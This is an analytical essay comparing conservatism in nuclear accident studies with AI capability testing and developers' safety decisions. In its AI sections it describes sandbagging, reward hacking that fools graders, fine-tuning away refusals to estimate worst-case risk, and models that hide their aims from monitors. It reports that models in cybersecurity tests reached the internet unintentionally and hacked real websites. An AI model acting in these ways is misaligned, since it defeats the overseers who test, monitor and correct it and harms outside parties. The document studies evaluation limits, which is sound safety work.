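NRC staff concluded that some earlier accident studies were "conservative to the point that predictions were not useful". The agency then tried to replace cautious estimates with realistic ones in a study of two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. It published the results in November 2012 as the *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*.

The team chose accidents that, according to existing risk assessments, would damage a reactor core at least once in a million years of operation. For accidents in which radioactive material could escape early or bypass the containment, the cut-off was once in 10 million years. The team also included one rarer accident at Surry because an earlier study had found it important. Most of the accidents were *station blackouts*, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. In a short-term blackout,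 the plant also loses the backup cooling that could otherwise run for some hours.

One computer program simulated how each accident would unfold inside the plant, and another simulated the spread of radioactive material, the evacuation and the resulting cancers. The team ran most accidents twice, with and without the portable pumps, generators and other emergency equipment that the NRC required after the 2001 terrorist attacks. When this equipment worked, the core stayed undamaged in every accident except Surry's short-term blackout and a variant of it. The team did not estimate how likely operators were to use the equipment successfully.

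#### The contrast with 1982

The report compared its results with a 1982 study of where to build reactors. That study applied the same set of assumed releases to 91 sites, regardless of plant design. In the worst case, every safety system failed and the containment was lost after an hour and a half. A study that assumes the loss of every safety system cannot show which systems are worth improving.

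| | 1982 worst case | SOARCA, without the added equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Release begins | After 1.5 hours | After 3.5 to 45 hours |
| Share of the core's caesium released | 67% | About 2% or less |
| Share of the core's iodine released | 45% | Mostly 0.5–2%, at most 16% |
| Early deaths from radiation | 92 at Peach Bottom, 45 at Surry | Essentially none |

The NRC gave three reasons for the smaller and later releases: researchers understood the physics better, the team modelled the plants in more detail, and the team concentrated on more likely accidents. Only the first two make an estimate more realistic, while the third changes which accidents the estimate describes.

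Analysts had long feared a blackout in which heat bursts a steam generator tube and lets radioactive material bypass the containment. In a detailed simulation of the Surry plant, the same heat soon broke another pipe inside the containment, and most of the material stayed in the building. An analyst who assumed the worst for each part of the accident separately would have missed this, because the conditions that burst the tube also limited the release.

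The report calculated that a long-term blackout at Peach Bottom would damage the core about 3 times in a million years, and would then give the average person within 10 miles a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 3 in 10 billion per year, compared with the NRC's safety goal of 2 in a million for all accidents together. But every cancer risk the report calculated for a particular accident is below 1 in 10 million per year, and it advises caution about risks that small because the team did not study every accident and such small numbers are uncertain.

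The results also depend heavily on the linear no-threshold model. For the long-term blackout at Peach Bottom, 99% of the cancer risk within 10 miles came from small doses to people who returned home. The estimated risk fell by a factor of more than 100 when the analysis excluded yearly doses below 620 millirem, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources and medical care. Pennsylvania lets people return only where they would receive less than 500 millirem a year, so this cut-off treats nearly all of the returning residents' doses as harmless.

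#### Criticism after Fukushima

In March 2011, when the study was nearly complete, an earthquake and tsunami caused a station blackout at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where several reactors are similar to those at Peach Bottom. Four months later, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, obtained a draft of SOARCA. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, argued that the draft largely confirmed the 1982 study it was meant to correct.

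Lyman pointed to the average cancer risk within 50 miles. For a short-term blackout at Peach Bottom, the draft put it at 160 deaths per million people, or about 880 deaths among 5.5 million residents. That was only about a third of the risk from the worst 1982 release, and he thought a threefold difference meant little when the uncertainties were so large. The final report's figures show the same pattern:

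| Distance from Peach Bottom | Deaths per million, 1982 release | Deaths per million, SOARCA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 miles | 3,300 | 210 | 16 |
| Within 20 miles | 1,800 | 570 | 3.2 |
| Within 50 miles | 460 | 190 | 2.4 |

Both columns use SOARCA's evacuation model. The difference is greatest near the plant, probably because most people within 10 miles would have left before SOARCA's release began, but not before the 1982 release did.

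He also objected that the study left out the kind of accident behind the worst 1982 case, a large pipe break followed by early failure of the containment. The NRC answered that decades of research had shown large early releases to be extremely improbable or physically impossible. That may be right, but the study is not a strong test of it because it mostly excluded very rare accidents.

The draft assumed that a fifth of the people 10 to 20 miles away would leave promptly without being told to, which Lyman thought unrealistic. He also criticised the NRC for reporting only averages across weather conditions. In the 1982 study, the average for Peach Bottom was 2,800 cancer deaths within 500 miles, but the figure for the worst weather was 37,000. Someone planning hospitals or evacuation routes would need the figures for bad weather as well as the average.

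Lyman's conclusion still goes too far. The early deaths disappeared, and the risk near the plant fell sharply. His comparison also assumes that the accident happens, although the two studies gave different frequencies for it. The 1982 results assumed the worst release would happen about once in 100,000 years of operation, while SOARCA estimated 3 short-term blackouts in 10 million years. A comparison of yearly risks from these two accidents would have to include this 30-fold difference, to the extent that the frequencies can be trusted.

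Fukushima also drew attention to the study's scope. An appendix to the final report discusses, among other things, accidents at several reactors at once, the pools that hold used fuel, and the study's practice of ending its simulated releases at 48 hours. An earthquake that cut the power to one of Peach Bottom's two reactors would probably cut it to both, so a realistic estimate for a single reactor could still understate the danger from the plant.

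### The wording dispute over Yucca Mountain

The EPA and the NRC also disagreed about how to judge a model that nobody could check. The Department of Energy had to show that nuclear waste buried at Yucca Mountain would meet the EPA's dose limit for 10,000 years. In its 1999 proposed rule, *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the EPA wanted the NRC to decide whether there was a "reasonable expectation" that the waste would meet the limit. The NRC preferred "reasonable assurance", the phrase it used when licensing reactors.

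The EPA thought that a standard designed for reactors would suit the Yucca Mountain waste repository badly. Engineers can watch a reactor for decades and correct their predictions, but nobody can do the same for waste over thousands of years. The agency worried that analysts who felt pressed for stronger proof would fill gaps in their knowledge with extreme values. In its final rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), it warned that such values could distract analysts from the processes that would determine how the repository behaved. If they misunderstood those processes, their "bounding analyses may not be bounding at all".

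The final rule therefore describes what a reasonable expectation involves. Under *40 C.F.R. § 197.14*, analysts should consider the full range of defensible values, not just extremes, and should not leave out an important factor because it is hard to measure. The second requirement guards against treating a danger as zero because it is poorly understood.

In its 1999 letter, the NRC staff replied that reasonable assurance did not mean concentrating on extreme values. The NRC's draft rules for the repository compared the *mean* dose with the limit. The EPA's final rule also used the mean, so the two agencies were closer than their wording suggested. In its proposal, the EPA had called reasonable expectation "less stringent" than the test for reactors, which may have encouraged the idea that its standard was weaker.

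The EPA also prescribed cautiously high values for a few important inputs and left the rest realistic. Its rule applied the dose limit to an imaginary person who lives directly above the contaminated groundwater and drinks two litres of it a day, but otherwise eats like people in the nearest farming community.

The staff's more practical objection was about how much water would dilute the waste. For its separate groundwater limits, the EPA had asked for comments on using volumes as small as 10 acre-feet, although about 4,000 acre-feet flow through the area each year. If the same amount of waste dissolved in 10 acre-feet instead of 4,000, the water would be 400 times as contaminated.

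Water can also raise or lower such an estimate. More rain seeping through the mountain would carry away more waste, but more groundwater would dilute it. If a wetter climate doubled both the leak and the flow of groundwater, the contamination in wells would stay about the same. An analyst who combined the leak from a wet climate with the groundwater flow of a dry one would estimate twice as much contamination by assuming a climate that could not exist.

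The NRC adopted "reasonable expectation" after all. Nevada, which opposed the repository, sued, arguing that the agency had replaced a tested standard with a vague one. The NRC told the judges that the two standards were "virtually indistinguishable", according to the 2004 appeals court ruling published by Justia. Nevada welcomed this as a concession, and the court did not have to decide the question.

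## Why AI capability tests give lower bounds

People who test AI models learn what a model can do only by watching it try. They therefore have no standard figure to adjust, unlike a reactor engineer, who can multiply the standard figure for the fuel's heat output by 1.2 when unsure of it. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but failing means either that the task is beyond the model or that the testers did not bring out its full ability.

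*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much the second explanation can matter. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

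*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities applies only to one testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation. It cites work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which better elicitation changed the results on some tasks much more than switching to a newer version of the model did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and describe how they obtained them.

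### Why models score below their ability

The best-measured reason that tests underestimate models is a shortage of computing power. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually stop a model after a set number of them. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. They ran every task at least five times per model and allowed more than one answer. The table shows the average gain on five of the benchmarks when they raised the limit from the top of its usual range.

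| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

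The FrontierMath figure is rough because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Results on the two software benchmarks improved little, mainly because their usual token limits are already high. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved those results by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. HealthBench results hardly improved at any token limit. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

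AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For frontier models, this was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The longest task in the suite took people 12 hours as of May 2026, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. About 8% of the tasks were beyond every model until the limit reached at least 10 million tokens. The number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a low limit rules out the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit. Over the past year, the frontier has advanced about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a fixed limit can understate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

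Models may perform better with more computing power than has been tested so far. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance kept rising with computing power, without levelling off.

A test can also be too easy to show where a model's ability ends. AISI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on its longest tasks, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so the tests could not show how the models would do on longer tasks.

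Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, asked OpenAI's gpt-oss model long-form questions about biological threats, on which human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. A version the team had trained to comply, and to be better at biology, outscored the experts. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that the difference between models with and without their safeguards grew with model size in two older families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. If that pattern holds generally, testing only the safeguarded version underestimates the abilities of larger models by more. However, the toolkit estimates dangerous ability from harmless questions, so it may overestimate that ability in models that are worse at the dangerous ones.

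Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than it could (*sandbagging*). AISI found in 2025 that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but this doesn't show that they do so unprompted. Sandbagging is harder to deal with than the other causes because more tokens and better tools may not help. Barnett and Thiergart think further training might force a model to show skills that people can supply examples of, but not skills that no person has.

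### What repeated failures show

Running a test more often reduces only one source of doubt, which is chance. A model that fails 20 attempts in a row could still have a success rate of about 14%, and the same calculation works for any number *n* of independent attempts. The upper limit *p* is the rate at which *n* straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

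*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 failures the limit is 1%, and getting it down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The rule gives slightly too high a limit for small samples, such as 15% instead of 14% after 20 failures. After five failures, the success rate could still be as high as 45%.

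The attempts also have to be independent. If testers run 20 different tasks five times each and the model fails all 100 attempts, the rule's upper bound of 3% may be too low, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it the other four times for the same reason. In the extreme case the repeats add nothing, and the testers can conclude from the 20 tasks only that the model can probably do fewer than about 15% of tasks of that kind.

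Even a perfect statistical bound holds only for the model, set-up and effort that produced it. If the first team had tested GPT-4 Turbo on 10,000 buffer overflows and it had exploited 5% of them, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 4.6% to 5.4%. The same model would still have gone on to exploit 71% with better scaffolding. The main uncertainty came from the set-up rather than chance, so a larger sample would only have made the testers more confident in a misleading figure.

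### Whether tests can give an upper bound

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put the lower bound in mathematical form. They rank dangers on a single scale and take the most severe one that testers detect as the estimate of the model's danger. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, with a detection rate of *k* per unit. The probability that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than *g* is then

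exp(−*kg*)

so the average shortfall is about 1/*k*. If *k* is 2, the estimate is half a unit too low on average, and testers cannot be 95% sure of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold until it is 1.5 units past it. If *k* is only 0.25, the average shortfall is 4 units and the model has to be 12 units past. In this model a test never detects a danger that isn't there, so all its errors are underestimates. Real tests make both kinds.

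In December 2024 Barnett and Thiergart gave an early statement of the stronger claim that evaluations cannot set an upper bound at all:

1. How well a model does depends on how well testers elicit its ability.
2. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as possible.
3. New tools, prompts or training may therefore let the model do things it failed to do in the test.
4. So a failed test is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

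The first three steps seem right. The fourth depends on how thorough the test was. Let *q* be the probability that the testers would have drawn the ability out if the model had it, and suppose they thought beforehand that it had a 50% chance of having it. After a failure, the chance is

0.5 × (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.5*q*)

For a weak test with a *q* of 30%, this is 41%, so the testers have learned very little from the failure. With a *q* of 80% it is 17%, and with 95% it is about 5%. Failures can therefore be good evidence of inability, but only if the testers know that *q* is high, and by the second step of the argument, they cannot measure it. They can look for signs that it is high. If a model's score stops rising as it gets more computing power, *q* is probably higher than if the score was still rising when the test ended. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor handling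 of long conversations can also make scores level off.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. Testers can assess misuse without finding everything a model could do, as long as they are better than the attackers at finding what is dangerous. That is possible if the testers can use unrestricted versions of the model and the attackers can't, which requires the developer to stop anyone stealing the model. Even then, testers are more likely to outdo amateurs than a well-funded state. The exception doesn't cover a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester had found.

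### Testing what an attacker could do

OpenAI tried to meet this standard for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025 as an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download and modify it. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and several million dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in "capture the flag" contests.

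The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. On OpenAI's biology tests, though, the trained model beat the company's o3 model only once, by one point. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version barely improved. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many tries might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

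According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this training did not bring the model to "High" capability. For biology, OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released version alone. It supports an upper estimate for attackers with similar resources and methods in mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about later attackers. The team listed ways it might have fallen short. Its training data was small and included no unknown flaws in real software, its scaffolding was simple, and an attacker might restore some of the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot withdraw it, so it remains available as tools improve.

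The team also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already get from other open-weight models. It did not retrain those models, so it compared gpt-oss near its most dangerous with the others closer to their ordinary level. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, which is the cautious direction of error when estimating *added* risk.

#### Trials with people

Retraining shows what a model can do, but many threats depend on what people can do with its help. In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly give some participants access to a model and let the others use only ordinary resources such as the internet. Both groups then attempt the same task, for instance a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon.

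*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, advises caution when trials comparing people with and without a model find no effect. If 4 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it in a hypothetical trial, the observed uplift is zero. But the 95% upper limit on the uplift is about 11 percentage points, so the model could have doubled the success rate even though the trial found no difference. Trials can also overstate the danger, because the organisers supply a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find.

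#### Margins below a threshold

Developers can also allow for abilities their tests missed by acting before a test result reaches the level that worries them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better elicitation techniques, or treating test results as valid only for a limited time.

Measured gains give some idea of how large a margin should be. AISI's estimate for the frontier rose sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14, when models got more computing power. If a developer tests with 2.5 million tokens and wants extra security for any model that can complete 14-hour attacks, it would need to act when the measured figure reaches 2 hours. Even that leaves no safety margin, because the factor of seven only corrects for a difference the developer should expect, much as part of the tenfold factors for chemicals does. Allowing for better scaffolding or further training would require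 a larger factor. A factor of seven would make little sense for a test like HealthBench, where extra computing power hardly changed the score.

Barnett and Thiergart object that relying on a margin means assuming that warning signs will appear before the dangerous skill does. A model might acquire the dangerous skill at the same time as the easier skill that testers watch for, or soon afterwards, before the next test. This seems more likely for skills that share a common cause, such as a general improvement in planning, than for a single skill that developers can test at increasing levels of difficulty.

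METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of 12 companies' policies set capability thresholds, but two of those nine, xAI's and Magic's, did not include a commitment to elicit models' full capabilities.

### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

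Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

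Other comparisons found smaller errors, or errors in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) but 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking benchmark. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

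These forecasts are a reason to distrust low estimates, but the missed predictions were not all independent mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. A forecaster who wrongly guessed that it wouldn't would have been too low on mathematics, programming and hacking. Some of the rise in scores also came from better elicitation. For example, the usual token limit for FrontierMath rose from 100,000 to 1 million.

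Forecasters were more accurate about the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there were none. Models have therefore exceeded expectations by much more on tests than in their measurable effects on the economy. This gap may exist because companies take time to adopt new tools, but we would also see it if test scores overstated how useful models are.

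### When scores are too high

A test score is a lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. A model may have seen the answers during training (*contamination*), or it may look them up. Solutions to many hacking puzzles are online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked the websites that published them before giving their model a browser, and they saw no cheating. A model may also satisfy the grader without doing the task (*reward hacking*). For example, it might write a program that recognises the grader's test cases and prints the expected answers, but does nothing useful for any other input.

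Generous scoring can inflate results too. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of up to 999 submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Feedback also affects how much repeated attempts help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the average score by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without that feedback. The larger gain may be realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but it is less realistic for a novice growing bacteria, who might not discover a mistake for weeks.

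Even if a model succeeds at a test without cheating, that success may not carry over to real work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that hacking puzzles capture only limited aspects of real attacks, and that benchmarks leave out obstacles such as obtaining dangerous materials. A high score on such a test puts a lower bound on how well the model can do at the puzzles, but not on how much damage an attacker could do with the model.

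Cheating or contamination can inflate a model's score while poor tools lower it. Suppose a model passes 40% of a set of tasks, and an audit finds that it cheated on a quarter of those it passed. The corrected score of 30% is a lower bound, and better tools might raise it to 60%. The two errors don't reliably cancel, and they are not equally easy to find. Auditors can look for cheating in the record of what the model did, although contamination may leave no trace there. The record of a failed attempt can reveal a broken tool or an early cut-off, but not what the model would have done with tools that nobody has built yet.

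## Which way AI developers lean in their risk decisions

Capability tests can rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, so a developer with an inconclusive result has to decide whether to apply safeguards anyway. A protective developer applies them until someone shows that they are unnecessary, while an evidential one waits until someone shows that the model is dangerous. The leading developers have taken both approaches, sometimes for the same model.

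### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, with stronger protections than any of its earlier models. The level is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risks. It was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, so it applied the Level 3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional action".

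The protections were fairly narrow. They made the model harder to steal and blocked certain requests related to weapons, so most users would never notice them. When overestimating a danger does so little harm, it makes sense to act on a small probability that the danger is real.

Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for Level 4, although a model's failure on tests cannot strictly prove that it lacks an ability. In practice, it must treat an ability as ruled out once the probability falls below a threshold the company has not stated. If that threshold were 1%, Anthropic would be treating a missed danger as 99 times as bad as needless protection.

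OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the model as "High" in biology, which it called a "precautionary approach".

A few weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss without treating it as High. The retraining experiments had given the company better grounds than usual to believe the ability was absent, so this was not necessarily a weaker standard, even though nobody can recall the model.

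Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a safety margin to account for uncertainty. The company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm, and designs early-warning tests with an alert threshold that a model should reach first. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections. How cautious this approach is depends on whether the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level is larger than the gain that better elicitation could bring, such as the sevenfold gain in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

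By 2026, doubt could also delay a release. OpenAI was slowing the launch of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising*. Delaying a release is far more disruptive than adding a filter that few users notice, so the same degree of doubt justifies a delay only if the feared harm is larger.

### From thresholds to overall judgments

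Before Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, its staff had to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular level, and they described tests as able to "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the revised policy, explains the new approach. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Anthropic still has to say whether a model has crossed its thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk that takes into account the model's abilities, its behaviour and the protections around it. It publishes these judgments in regular risk reports and updates them in system cards.

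The change makes sense because a capability threshold leaves out how well the safeguards work, and the chance of harm is what ultimately matters. By 2026 the strongest models were also getting top marks on many of Anthropic's tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out.

Anthropic's old policy worked like one of the EPA's default assumptions. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, it had to apply the corresponding protections. Under the new policy, that doubt is one consideration among many, and outsiders cannot see how much weight Anthropic gave it. The EPA similarly loosened its test for departing from a default.

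Anthropic also says that once a model has the protections for a threshold, the company may look less closely at whether the model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort, but if assessors already count a model as dangerous, they will give a more dangerous successor the same verdict and may not notice that the protections have become too weak.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic judged four risks from Mythos Preview. It thought the model could provide specific, useful information about known chemical and biological weapons, but that its safeguards kept the resulting risk "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from *misalignment*, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded, with less confidence than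 for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which it defined as fitting two years of progress into one.

Some of Anthropic's inputs were protective. On the automated biology tests, it reported the highest score by any version of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. It also measured the model's help against the tools available in 2023, a weak baseline that makes the help look larger. Its conclusions read like best estimates, since it introduces them with phrases such as "we believe" and gives no percentile or range.

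The argument about misalignment rested largely on evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimated separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful, such as sabotaging safety research, and how likely the attempt was to get past monitoring and security. Anthropic thought an attempt unlikely partly because it had trained the model in a broadly similar way to earlier models, in which it had seen no signs of dangerous goals. Those models could not reliably hide their aims, so Anthropic would have expected to see signs if any of them had had such goals.

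This is reasonable evidence, but it weakens as models get better at hiding things. Anthropic accepted this and gave the argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than its recent predecessors. It also disclosed finding mistakes late in its evaluation that might have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

Anthropic's most protective decision about Mythos Preview was to withhold it from general release, which the company said its policy had not required. Anthropic withheld the model mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Instead, the company gave it to a limited number of partners for defensive work.

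#### A threshold that moved

In April, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon covered any model that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team make something far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models had already crossed it, because they make such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant something more like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. By September, the threshold covered only models that could "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise such a project needs.

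The literal version would have been a poor threshold, since any good research assistant could cross it. Even so, raising a threshold after models have reached it has the same effect as lowering the estimate of what they can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes need to loosen their rules, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a model is about to trigger a rule. He also expects them to sometimes treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold when it technically has not.

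### From "very low" to "low" in August

Anthropic described the risk from misalignment in nearly the same words for almost a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models that Anthropic had deployed by that summer. The rating stayed at very low in February and April 2026. In June, the system card for Claude Mythos 5 rated the risk "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) then corrected the summary. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that the company had assessed Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, as posing a very low risk.

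Three weeks later, Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026), which changed the rating to low. The report bases its argument on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to act against their developer without being detected. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to be widespread in a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from any remaining misalignment. The last is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

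Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic thought these arguments probably still supported "very low". It chose "low" because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests.

This sounds like a protective adjustment, but it may only have brought the rating closer to the expected value. Most of the argument depends on the first claim, because a model that could hide its actions would also leave fewer warning signs for Anthropic to find. In an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the first claim is true and 1 in 1,000 if it is false. If Anthropic is 90% sure of the claim, the expected risk is

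0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 9,200

The expected risk is 11 times the most likely figure of 1 in 100,000, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. If Anthropic's confidence in the claim falls to 80%, the expected risk nearly doubles, to about 1 in 4,800, while the most likely figure stays the same. A company that raised its rating for this reason would be correcting a best guess that had ignored the worse possibility, without yet adding any margin of safety.

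The cybersecurity tests gave Anthropic reason to doubt that it would have noticed any serious misbehaviour by its models. According to Mowshowitz, the models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during testing, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic learned of this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Mowshowitz also argues that the earlier rating of "very low" was illogical, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He would rate the total as "medium", but he adds that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium", so any choice between them is partly subjective. For the same reason, readers of June's correction had no way to tell which of the two ratings was the mistake.

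#### A correction to February's rating

Anthropic also revised its February estimate of biological weapons risk from very low to low. Contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February estimate had therefore assumed protection that the filters were not providing everywhere. Cautious assumptions about the model's abilities could not have corrected this error about the safeguards.

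Anthropic also raised a third rating, for the risk from automated research, from very low in February to low by August. METR, which saw some non-public material, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the February rating. Its objections included the rigour of the overall argument and Anthropic's interpretation of its results. Axios reported that Anthropic also warned in August that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

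All three ratings that changed between February and August went up. If the first ratings had been unbiased, some corrections should have gone down. Growing abilities could explain two of the changes but not the one to the biology rating, because there Anthropic was correcting its view of a period that had already passed. Three related changes at one company are weak evidence of a general bias, but they do suggest that Anthropic's early ratings contained little deliberate caution.

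### Opposite burdens of proof in September

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and released the same model with stricter safeguards to everyone else as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two releases contains both kinds of conservatism.

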